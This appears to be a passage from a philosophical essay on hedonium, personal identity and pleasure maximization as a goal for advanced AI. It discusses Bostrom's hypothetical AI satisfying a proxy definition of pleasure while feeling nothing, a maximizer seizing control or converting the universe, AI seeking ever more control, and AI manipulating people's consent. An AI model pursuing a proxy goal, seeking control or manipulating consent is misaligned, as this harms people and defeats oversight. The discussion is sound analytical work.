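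Hawkins argues that identity doesn't explain the difference. In a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a captor tells you that he will erase your mind, give the person who wakes up false memories, and then torture that person. Fearing the torture makes sense, which suggests that you would be there to feel it. By the same reasoning, Chloe would survive her alteration. Theories that locate the self in a person's values or life story have the opposite problem, because they may count Sharon as a new person after her treatment. She tentatively prefers an explanation based on transition costs, since someone who changes radically has to find new friends and new work, and may spend years without either.

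That explanation would not give a hedonist a reason to spare the cellist. Hedonium needs no friends or career, so their loss does no harm once the transition is over, and Hawkins observes that simple hedonism would recommend radical change far more often than other theories. Williams's story is more helpful. Suppose someone planned to turn the cellist's atoms into dolorium. She would fear dying, but it is hard to see why she should also fear the dolorium's pain as her own. If she shouldn't, she has no reason to look forward to the hedonium's pleasure either. Her case differs from that of Williams's victim because conversion would take her brain apart, while the captor leaves the victim's brain in place.

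On two of the main theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, an adult would survive recalibration but not conversion. On the psychological criterion, a person continues through overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. On the biological criterion, a person continues as long as the same living organism does. Recalibration would preserve the organism and most of the psychological links, while conversion would destroy both.

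### Closed, empty and open individualism

These theories assume that a person can last from one day to the next. Emilsson calls the common-sense version of this belief closed individualism, on which you start existing at birth, stop at death, and are a single stream of consciousness in between. Empty individualism, which he associates with Buddhism, is the view that you exist only for one moment of experience and that a different being has the next one. Open individualism, which he associates with Hinduism, is the view that there is only one consciousness and that everyone is that consciousness. He argues that the feeling of lasting through time can't show which view is right because it is compatible with all three, since even a momentary self could have the illusion of having been there all along.

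Closed individualism supports the ordinary reaction. Conversion would kill the cellist, and recalibration probably wouldn't.

Pearce often talks like an empty individualist. He said on the podcast that whoever wakes up in the morning is only a "namesake" of the person who fell asleep, and that people fall asleep without fear because they believe they will be reincarnated in the morning. He regards lasting selves as fictions, but ones we couldn't live without. If he is right, the cellist won't survive until tomorrow whatever she chooses, so loss of self is not by itself a reason against conversion.

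On this view, however, recalibration would not preserve the cellist either. Pearce asks people to imagine waking up tomorrow in an extremely good mood, but the person who woke up would be somebody else. All the cellist's possible successors would be different people from her, so she would need some other basis for choosing between them. A classical utilitarian would choose hedonium because it would feel the most pleasure. Someone who cared about the cellist's projects would choose the recalibrated woman, who might still make peace with the brother.

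According to open individualism, the cellist is present in every experience, so she would be present in the hedonium. Emilsson thinks people who hold this view are less afraid of altering their minds, since they expect to be whoever results. But open individualism gives her no reason to offer her own body for conversion. Hedonium made from an asteroid would be just as much her, so as long as asteroids remained, she could have the bliss without giving up her life as a cellist.

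Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), argued that identity may not be what matters in survival. Suppose surgeons put each half of your brain into a new body, and both of the people who wake up remember your life and carry on your plans. They are two people, so they can't both be you. But your relation to each of them contains everything it would have contained if the other had died during surgery. Parfit concluded that we should care about the psychological connection rather than identity, since the connection usually accompanies identity but can occur without it.

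This counts against conversion. Parfit's psychological connection consists of memories, intentions and character, and recalibration would keep most of these while conversion would keep none. The cellist can therefore give up the idea of an enduring self and still have a reason to prefer recalibration. She would lose that reason only if she also denied that connections between her mind at one moment and the next give her any special stake in the future.

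### "Reprogrammed or retired"

This advantage depends on how much of a person recalibration would preserve. Pearce tells cautious audiences that a higher set-point need not change their values or relationships. But when Joy asked in the same 2025 interview whether the future had any place for human or human-like minds, Pearce said no. In his view, "archaic humans should be reprogrammed or retired", and so should all other animals. On the 2020 podcast, he predicted that posthuman minds would differ from ours far more than waking differs from dreaming, and called talk of "identity" between them and us "quite fanciful". Memories might also be lost, because he thinks that once people have done everything possible to prevent suffering, they should in some sense want to forget the whole Darwinian era.

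Part of the conflict is a difference in timescale. The reassurance concerns one person's next few years, while the remark about identity concerns minds that may have explored new kinds of consciousness for billions of years. A long series of small upgrades could lead from one to the other. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each upgrade preserves 95% of the remaining links between the cellist's mind and her original one. About 8% of the links would be left after 50 upgrades (0.95⁵⁰), and about 0.6% after 100. Because each stage overlaps heavily with the one before, the result might still be her under the psychological criterion, but someone who cares about direct links, as Parfit's argument allows, would find almost nothing of her left.

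Gradual change alone can't justify hedonic recalibration, because it could also turn a person into hedonium. If a cellist lost one memory a week until only bliss remained, each stage would be psychologically continuous with the one before it almost to the end.

Consent separates the two routes better. A person who has been upgraded can still refuse the next upgrade, but at some stage on the way to hedonium nobody is left to refuse. Pearce expects people to keep accepting upgrades, and asks whether you would rather be a hedonic billionaire or a hedonic trillionaire. Still, "should be reprogrammed or retired" is a judgement about what ought to happen regardless of what people choose, and he doesn't tell Joy what would happen to someone who refuses both.

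The most charitable interpretation is that unmodified humans would die out as parents chose different genes for their children. Pearce supports this reading in the forum discussion *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, where he says the law should uphold the sanctity of life, which he regards as a fiction, because abandoning it would probably have worse consequences. But he also told Joy that genomes prone to suffering will persist indefinitely unless all prospective parents accept gene editing for their offspring. A right to refuse would therefore conflict with his goal, and the children can't consent whether or not their parents edit their genes.

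People's preferences might survive even if their selves don't. Pearce said on the podcast that a world of gradients of bliss could conserve people's existing values and preferences "for the most part". But conserving a preference doesn't guarantee satisfying it, as his own example shows. The supporters of fifty rival football teams can't all see their team win, but with higher set-points they could all be happy whatever the result. That would be a real improvement on misery, but the losing teams' supporters still wouldn't get what they prefer. Similarly, for someone who wants to make peace with her brother, feeling fine when he doesn't answer the phone is no substitute.

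Pearce's reassurance is therefore believable for the early stages of recalibration, when the cellist would probably still be the same person, at least on the ordinary view of personal identity. Her distant successors would not be the same person as her, and Pearce doesn't think they should be.

### Hedonium where nobody lives

On the forum, Pearce said he didn't know whether a benevolent superintelligence would conserve something like existing life-forms or optimize their matter for bliss. He called "compassionate conservation" a workable compromise. His remarks about cats show that he favors this compromise largely because of public opinion. He would not be sad if the cat family peacefully went extinct, but most people are horrified by the idea, so he proposes genetically altering tigers to stop them killing.

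Pearce has also suggested dividing the universe between utilitronium and minds living on gradients of bliss. A utilitronium shockwave would start at the edge of the biosphere, or of posthuman civilization, and spread outwards, leaving those minds a "negligible island" inside. He calls this inelegant in theory but effective in practice, because most objectors would presumably be indifferent to matter outside their own world. He writes that someone asked today about converting an anonymous rock on the far side of the Moon would most likely shrug.

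Bostrom describes a similar division in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage quoted by the mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014) in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. If an AI acted on the true morality, and that morality required the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, Bostrom would be inclined to let it convert everything except the Milky Way. Humans and animals could flourish there for billions of years while the AI used "a hundred billion galaxies" to maximize pleasure.

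If galaxies yield equal amounts of hedonium, a maximizer that preserves one out of a hundred billion loses about a billionth of one per cent of the possible happiness. The true loss would be slightly smaller, because the people in the preserved galaxy would be happy too.

A strict maximizer would still refuse to leave the Milky Way as a preserve, because converting it would add to the total even if a hundred billion other galaxies were already hedonium. Haggstrom objects on moral grounds to the argument that the Milky Way is only a small fraction of the whole. The decision affects only the Milky Way, so what happens elsewhere is irrelevant, and pointing to the other galaxies may be like excusing a murder because seven billion people are still alive. Choosing the preserve might mean 10²⁴ flourishing beings where there could have been 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, which by utilitarian standards would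 be far worse than any immoral act in history.

Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and objects only to Bostrom's claim that it is consistent with "placing great weight on morality". He is right that if classical utilitarianism is true, the preserve's small share of the universe doesn't justify it. People who reject that theory can instead argue that the preserve's inhabitants have a claim not to be killed, which would hold even if the Milky Way were half the universe.

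But a maximizer that had not yet won control should accept the bargain. If trying to take everything had a 50% chance of success, agreeing to the preserve would be better as long as it raised that chance by more than about five parts in a trillion. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) makes a similar case for dividing resources between humans and digital minds that get far more well-being out of each unit. If the digital minds received 99.99% of everything and humans 0.01%, a total utilitarian would consider the result about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as desirable as keeping everything, because the digital minds would create enormous wealth.

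Humans would get far more here than in Bostrom's preserve, since 0.01% of a hundred billion galaxies is ten million galaxies. The digital minds also need not be hedonium, and could have friendships and achievements. Pearce would still reject the terms because he thinks digital computers can't have unified experiences, so in his view humanity would be giving away 99.99% of the universe without creating any happiness.

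Shulman and Bostrom think a bargain that protects humans alongside digital minds would be hard to keep. Once the digital minds exist, a simple utilitarian would transfer everything to them and let humanity perish if it was no longer useful. They suggest, as one remedy, creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the agreement. They compare the resulting privileges for humans to the protection that societies give to elderly people, white rhinos and the British royal family. They also ask whether it is objectionable to engineer minds to consent.

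Pearce's version has two further difficulties. First, the region outside the island may be inhabited. On the forum, Pearce hoped that our successors would send rescue missions to any planet within reach where animals suffer, so the probes would have to distinguish such planets from bare rock and treat them differently. Second, dividing the territory does not reduce the risk that faulty probes would make dolorium, and that risk alone is enough to rule out a launch on Pearce's own ethics.

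Converting rock on the Moon is a useful test case because it threatens nobody's identity, so anyone who objects to it must have another reason. They might want to save the material for later generations, value untouched places, or doubt that bliss is worth creating if nobody who feels it can think or love. The last objection is a disagreement with classical utilitarianism itself, so dividing up territory would not resolve it.

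Indifference to converting the rock is also awkward for classical utilitarians. Their theory implies that hedonium is extremely valuable, so people who accepted it would be enthusiastic about the conversion. Indifference suggests that most people see no harm in hedonium but not much good in it either. However, Pearce is only guessing how people would respond, and those who don't mind losing one rock may still object to converting every star.

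The closest thing to survey evidence is a poll in which the physicist Max Tegmark asked readers to choose among twelve futures from his book *Life 3.0*. *Superintelligence survey* (2017) gives results from the first 14,866 respondents. According to Lucas Perry, who hosted the 2020 podcast, most preferred an egalitarian or a libertarian utopia. The Future of Life Institute's *AI aftermath scenarios* explains that in both, humans live peacefully alongside cyborgs and uploaded minds. "Descendants", in which AIs replace humanity but give it a graceful exit, came fifth.

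Perry attributes the ranking to closed individualism and predicts that teaching people about the philosophy of identity would change it. The poll can't confirm this because its respondents selected themselves, it included no question about their beliefs on personal identity, and hedonium was not among the options. Many of them may have ranked "Descendants" low just because they wanted humanity to continue, which an empty individualist could also want.

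## Pleasure maximization as a goal for advanced AI

A powerful enough AI could bring about one of the futures in Tegmark's poll, and which one might depend on the goal its developers gave it. Writers on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, have long used hedonium as a cautionary example. According to the LessWrong wiki, an AI programmed to "maximize happiness" might fill the universe with hedonium. Some people welcome that prospect, while others cite their dislike of it as evidence that happiness is not all they value.

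### Bostrom's hedonist AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is pleasure. It turns matter into computronium, which is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and uses it to run euphoric digital minds. It leaves out memory, perception, language and executive function (planning and self-control) to free computing power for more minds. Bostrom gives four examples of shortcuts the AI could take, and the right-hand column here lists possible ways each could fail.

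| Shortcut | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Simulate only the reward circuitry | The circuitry may produce wanting without liking |
| Simulate the brain coarsely, without lower-level processes | The feeling may depend on the missing detail |
| Look up stored results instead of repeating a calculation | The calculation may have felt good, but reading out the result may not |
| Let many minds share most of their machinery | There may be only one pleasure, which the AI counts many times |

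The AI will satisfy its definition of pleasure in the easiest way, even if that produces no pleasure. Suppose its programmers defined pleasure as a pattern of activity in a simulated reward circuit, but in human brains this pattern only accompanies pleasure. The AI would fill galaxies with machinery that reproduces the pattern and feels nothing. It might understand that the programmers meant something else, but it would have no reason to stop, because its goal is to satisfy the definition they gave it.

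Making the AI uncertain about its definition of pleasure may do little to stop it from taking shortcuts that could eliminate pleasure. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that each shortcut lets the same resources run ten times as many minds and has an independent 90% chance of preserving their pleasure. Taking all four would produce 10,000 times as many minds, with a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that they feel pleasure. The expected total pleasure would be 6,561 times higher, so a strict maximizer would take all four and accept a 34% risk of a universe without pleasure.

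The EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* lists Bostrom's three types of catastrophic failure, all of which can occur when an AI maximizes pleasure. Building machinery that feels nothing would be a "perverse instantiation", which satisfies the goal in a way the programmers did not intend. Covering galaxies with it would be "infrastructure profusion". If the machinery suffered instead, the AI would commit "mind crime", the mistreatment of computer processes that matter morally.

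### Yudkowsky's objection and the hedonist reply

Many critics would reject Bostrom's AI even if its definition were perfect. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, recalls meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would never take them. Stock replied that they would be far more fun than real science, and each was surprised by the other.

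Yudkowsky accepts that people tend to do what makes them happy, but denies that happiness is therefore their only reason. If he takes ibuprofen while writing a blog post, he values the relief from his headache, but he also values the post. To reduce all value to happiness, a hedonist must show that happiness is the only consequence that ever counts, which is much harder than showing that it is always present, or even always the most important.

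He doesn't value things that nobody experiences, either, such as a screensaver drawing beautiful pictures in a locked room. For him, discovery has its full value when someone really discovers something and enjoys it. For the same reason, he would be disturbed if people fell in love with mindless simulations, even if they never found out, and he would refuse to join them even if a pill could make him forget. He also cares whether people reach a good outcome through their own efforts, which measuring their pleasure would not reveal.

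One reader of the essay replied that if Yudkowsky values real discovery, valuing it must make him happy. This reply makes hedonism true by definition. It is also no reason to build hedonium, since whatever people chose instead would count as happiness too.

*Hedonium is AI Alignment*, an essay on LessWrong, offers the better reply that such intuitions mistake the usual signs of value for value itself. In its example, Jack sees two piles of banknotes from too far away to read them, and picks the larger pile, which holds $1 bills, over the smaller one, which holds $100 bills. The essay argues that people make a similar mistake about variety. Five seconds at a beach and five at a waterfall sound better than ten at the beach, but only because we imagine the change of scene adding excitement. The essay concludes that if every moment feels equally good in both cases, neither is better. By this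 reasoning, a lifetime of staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss is better than a happy middle-class American life, and so is the same bliss in a unit of hedonium.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, the essay measures a moment's "valence" by how strongly you would prefer to relive it. Yudkowsky could give a fake discovery a low score on that measure however good it felt, so maximizing valence might not mean maximizing pleasure. Second, the essay argues that because conscious experiences completely describe a situation, its value must be the sum of their separate values. But a complete list of notes also describes a melody, and people don't judge a melody by adding up how good each note sounds alone. Variety, or a friendship that both people feel, could matter as a relation between experiences without adding anything beyond them.

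Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, challenges hedonists who trust the conviction that pleasure is good but dismiss other moral convictions. He grants that this conviction is unusually strong, and that the conviction that pain is bad is even stronger, but asks whether its source is any more reliable than the source of the others. If evolution and habit gave us our attachment to friendship, they presumably also gave us our attachment to pleasure. Carlsmith has defended hedonium against people who talk about pleasure with disdain. His argument allows that pleasure is worth wanting, but undermines the claim that it is the only thing we can be sure is worth wanting.

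### Armstrong on what a happy program would need

Anyone who accepts pleasure maximization as the goal must still define pleasure for the AI. In *Hedonium's semantic problem* (2015), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong starts with the crudest possible hedonium, a program that holds a counter called "My_happiness" at its maximum and repeatedly states that it has ultimate happiness. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same program would describe a universe of agony. A change in English can't turn bliss into agony, so the program must have contained only a label for happiness.

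Armstrong thinks a mind's symbols get their meaning from a close enough match with the world around it. During a battle, Napoleon's thoughts let him predict what the troops will do. If random particles happened to form a brain that matched his, it would have no troops around it, its predictions would fail, and it would probably disintegrate at once. Armstrong proposes three tests for real meaning: the mind predicts things reasonably well, its symbols are related in a way that allows only one sensible interpretation, and its concepts have the right features without programmers having put them there.

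These tests rule out much of what Bostrom's AI would do. If the blissful state includes remembering one's previous happiest moment, the program must actually store and retrieve memories. If someone relabelled "memory" as "spatula", an outside analyst would have to conclude that "spatula" meant memory. If the state includes expecting something, the program must sometimes be right and sometimes wrong. A loop that replays one identical moment will always be right or always be wrong, so it no longer expects anything. Running one program a trillion times may also be no different from running it once and playing back a recording. Armstrong ends up with varied agents who explore their surroundings and are extremely happy. He probably wouldn't object to a universe of them, but doubts that "hedonium" is a good name for it.

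One reader replied that consciousness researchers ask other questions, such as whether information is available throughout a mind and whether the mind experiences it as happening now. An animal might meet those conditions and be as happy as any human, in which case the need for complexity would only limit how densely an AI could pack pleasure. Another reader said that human brains under constant stimulation would presumably feel real pleasure without having much of a life. Armstrong, who called his essay "an argument, not a conclusion", answered that such people were arguably lobotomized already if we could lobotomize them without changing anything.

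The argument has little force against hedonium made of living tissue, because anyone who identifies feelings with physical states, as Pearce does, can say that the tissue feels good whatever people call it. The argument is much stronger against software, where a designer has to explain why a stored number amounts to pleasure rather than pain. The number alone isn't enough, because zero on a program's reward scale is arbitrary.

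Illusionists about consciousness are more hopeful because they think engineers could learn what to build from a full account of the brain's mechanism. They accept that pain hurts but deny that it has any private ingredient beyond what the brain does. *Illusionists should try to build hedonium* compares people who doubt this to a biologist who has learned how organisms grow and reproduce and still asks what makes them alive. The essay gives illusionism a probability of about 60% and proposes that a small team start work before AI becomes much more capable, though not with the aim of filling the universe. Researchers would still have to decide which features of pleasure matter morally, as the essay concedes, and an AI would need the answer before it started to build. For example, people often laugh when they are pleased, but many animals can't, and this presumably doesn't make the animals'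 pleasure worthless.

### Why Pearce thinks digital computers feel nothing

When you watch a red ball roll across a floor, separate groups of nerve cells handle its colour, shape and motion, but you experience one ball in one scene. This is called phenomenal binding. It can partly fail after brain damage, as in people with simultanagnosia, who can't take in more than one object at a time. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) argues that without binding there is no mind, only a collection of parts, and that digital computers can't achieve it.

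In the 2025 interview, Pearce and Joy discuss a thought experiment in which a speck of experience replaces each 1 and 0 in a computer. Pearce takes this possibility seriously because he thinks experience is the intrinsic nature of all physical things. He argues that running a program would make the specks change in the right order, but nothing would join them into one mind, however fast or complicated the program. Similarly, he argues that the population of China would not become a single mind, however well its members were connected.

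The same reasoning seems to show that 86 billion separate nerve cells can't form a mind either. Pearce proposes that brains solve this problem through quantum coherence, in which a physical system behaves as one indivisible whole. Tegmark calculated that heat destroys such states in the brain within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Pearce suggests that a mind is a rapid sequence of these brief states. He acknowledges that this isn't a mainstream view and proposes to test it by looking for quantum interference in nervous tissue.

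If that test failed, his case against computers would fail too. Brains have unified experiences, so if they don't rely on quantum coherence, ordinary processing must be able to produce binding, and computers might be capable of it too. Pearce concedes that his project "would be transformed" in that case, presumably because machines could suffer. Shulman and Bostrom, by contrast, assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious.

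If Pearce is right, hedonium on computers is impossible. Bostrom's AI could destroy all existing happiness to make room for hedonium, copy every process in a blissful brain, and still produce no pleasure. Dolorium on computers would also be impossible, so faulty software could not torture anyone. To make real hedonium, an AI would have to grow it from living tissue or some other material capable of binding.

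If an AI converted the universe into machines meant to feel euphoria, but the machines felt nothing, a classical utilitarian would regard the result as a total loss. Once the conversion was over, however, the universe would contain no suffering, so under his own theory Pearce could fault the result only for its lack of happiness. An AI that tried and failed to maximize pleasure could therefore become the benevolent world-destroyer that people associate with negative utilitarianism.

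### Intelligence and benevolence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine could have the final goal of making paperclips, and learning more about the world would only make it better at making them.

Pearce agrees about machines that feel nothing. In 2012 he wrote that programmers might set one to convert the world into either utilitronium or dolorium "without the slightest insight" into the significance of what it was doing. He repeated the point to Joy in 2025, after the success of large language models, which he admitted had surprised him.

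Pearce disagrees about what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence, a mind that understands subjective experience as well as mathematics and physics. His model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which seeing someone else cut themselves can hurt as much as being cut. A person with a perfected form of it could not casually injure others, because they would feel the pain too. Pearce also argues that pain itself gives a reason to stop it. Nobody with a hand in a fire has to work out whether to remove it. In his view, a mind that knows about another's agony but thinks it doesn't matter has failed to represent that agony properly, and so is less intelligent than it seems.

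This argument assumes too quickly that feeling someone's pain leads to helping them. Someone who feels another person's pain wants the feeling to stop, but could stop it by looking away or switching off the synaesthesia. Pearce thinks a sufficiently intelligent mind would see that its own point of view has no special importance, but that is a further moral claim, and egoists deny it. He also includes empathy in his definition of full-spectrum superintelligence, so a system without empathy could outwit humanity and not count as one. Pearce's own view does not rule out the orthogonality thesis for any digital computer.

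His account of benevolence also conflicts with his plans for biology. He wants posthumans to be physically unable to have unpleasant experiences, and told Joy that such states should eventually become "inconceivable". Yet he says that only those who have never felt pain can doubt that it matters. By that standard, minds that had never been below hedonic zero would lack the full understanding of suffering that is supposed to make them benevolent. Keeping records of suffering wouldn't give them that understanding, since insentient computers can keep records too.

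Full-spectrum benevolence would not clearly protect anyone from conversion either. Pearce writes that a mind with such benevolence could never wantonly hurt you, but might turn your matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel". He does not mention consent there. He also thinks it conceivable that ideal superintelligences would have to launch a utilitronium shockwave, though he leaves open whether they should prefer planet-sized minds with sublime experiences or the largest possible number of tiny pleasures.

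Pearce now thinks that only digital AI could rescue suffering animals on other planets, but he also thinks such an AI would not understand what suffering is. Humans would have to define suffering in advance, for alien nervous systems that nobody had examined. Bostrom's programmers face the same problem in defining pleasure.

### How much is lost if one goal wins

In *No Easy Eutopia*, written for the research group Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that only a narrow range of futures achieve most of the value possible, and that futures which seem wonderful may fall far short. They measure value with gambles, so that the best future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other.

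This test shows how much a classical utilitarian would risk for hedonium. In the earlier example, the same energy yielded 97 units of pleasure in a blissful civilization and 2,000 as hedonium. A 5% chance of hedonium has an expected value of 100 units, so the utilitarian should give up the civilization for it and accept a 95% chance of extinction.

Someone who values many things would see hedonium as a disaster. *No Easy Eutopia* also considers treating a future's value as the product of several factors. If those factors were pleasure, freedom and friendship, hedonium would get the maximum score for pleasure but zero for the other two, so its total value would be zero. If the factors were added instead, enough pleasure could outweigh the lack of freedom and friendship. So the choice between adding and multiplying can matter more than how much weight pleasure gets.

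These comparisons can mislead if people forget that the fractions are relative to the best possible future. Moorhouse says in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value need not be barren. Our own world without its pain might score that low. A narrow target also need not be hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers aim for them. However, engineers agreed on what counted as flying, while people disagree about whether hedonium is the best future or one of the worst.

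That disagreement is a reason not to give an AI either answer as a fixed goal, and leading developers don't. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to spread their confidence across ethical views rather than adopt a fixed framework. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells models to consider the benefit of humanity when interpreting its principles, but not to pursue that benefit directly unless instructed. Both documents describe what the companies intend, which training may not produce.

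### Gradients of bliss as an instruction

Pearce's goal keeps people alive and thinking, so it might seem safer to give an AI. The instruction would have to state that existing minds must survive, because a world without any experiences also has none below hedonic zero. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence would be difficult to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to follow the instructions.

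The AI would still need a correct measure of pleasure, including where zero lies. If it relied on a numerical score, it could raise the score without changing how anyone feels, as in Tomasik's headache example. If it relied on what people say, it could make them unable to complain. And if it tried to minimize the chance of suffering returning, it would always have a reason to seek more control, because the risk would never disappear.

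A large advantage of gradients of bliss is that mistakes would be easier to find. Recalibrated people could report that something felt wrong, compare their lives with what they remember, and ask the AI to stop. Researchers could try the change on a few volunteers before offering it to anyone else. Hedonium can't report anything, and a pleasure-maximizing AI would have no reason to wait for a report. Unlike an instruction to maximize pleasure, an instruction to reach a certain level of well-being also gives the AI a point at which it has done enough.

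This advantage depends on people being free to refuse, so the instruction would need a rule about consent. The rule would have to do more than require people to say yes, because an AI could persuade them or change their preferences first. Pearce expects that AI without feelings will soon argue for abolitionism more convincingly than he can. The rule would have to limit such persuasion, let people reverse the change, and specify who decides for children and animals. It would also have to let people who refused treatment go on suffering, which Pearce could accept for adults but not for the children they might have.
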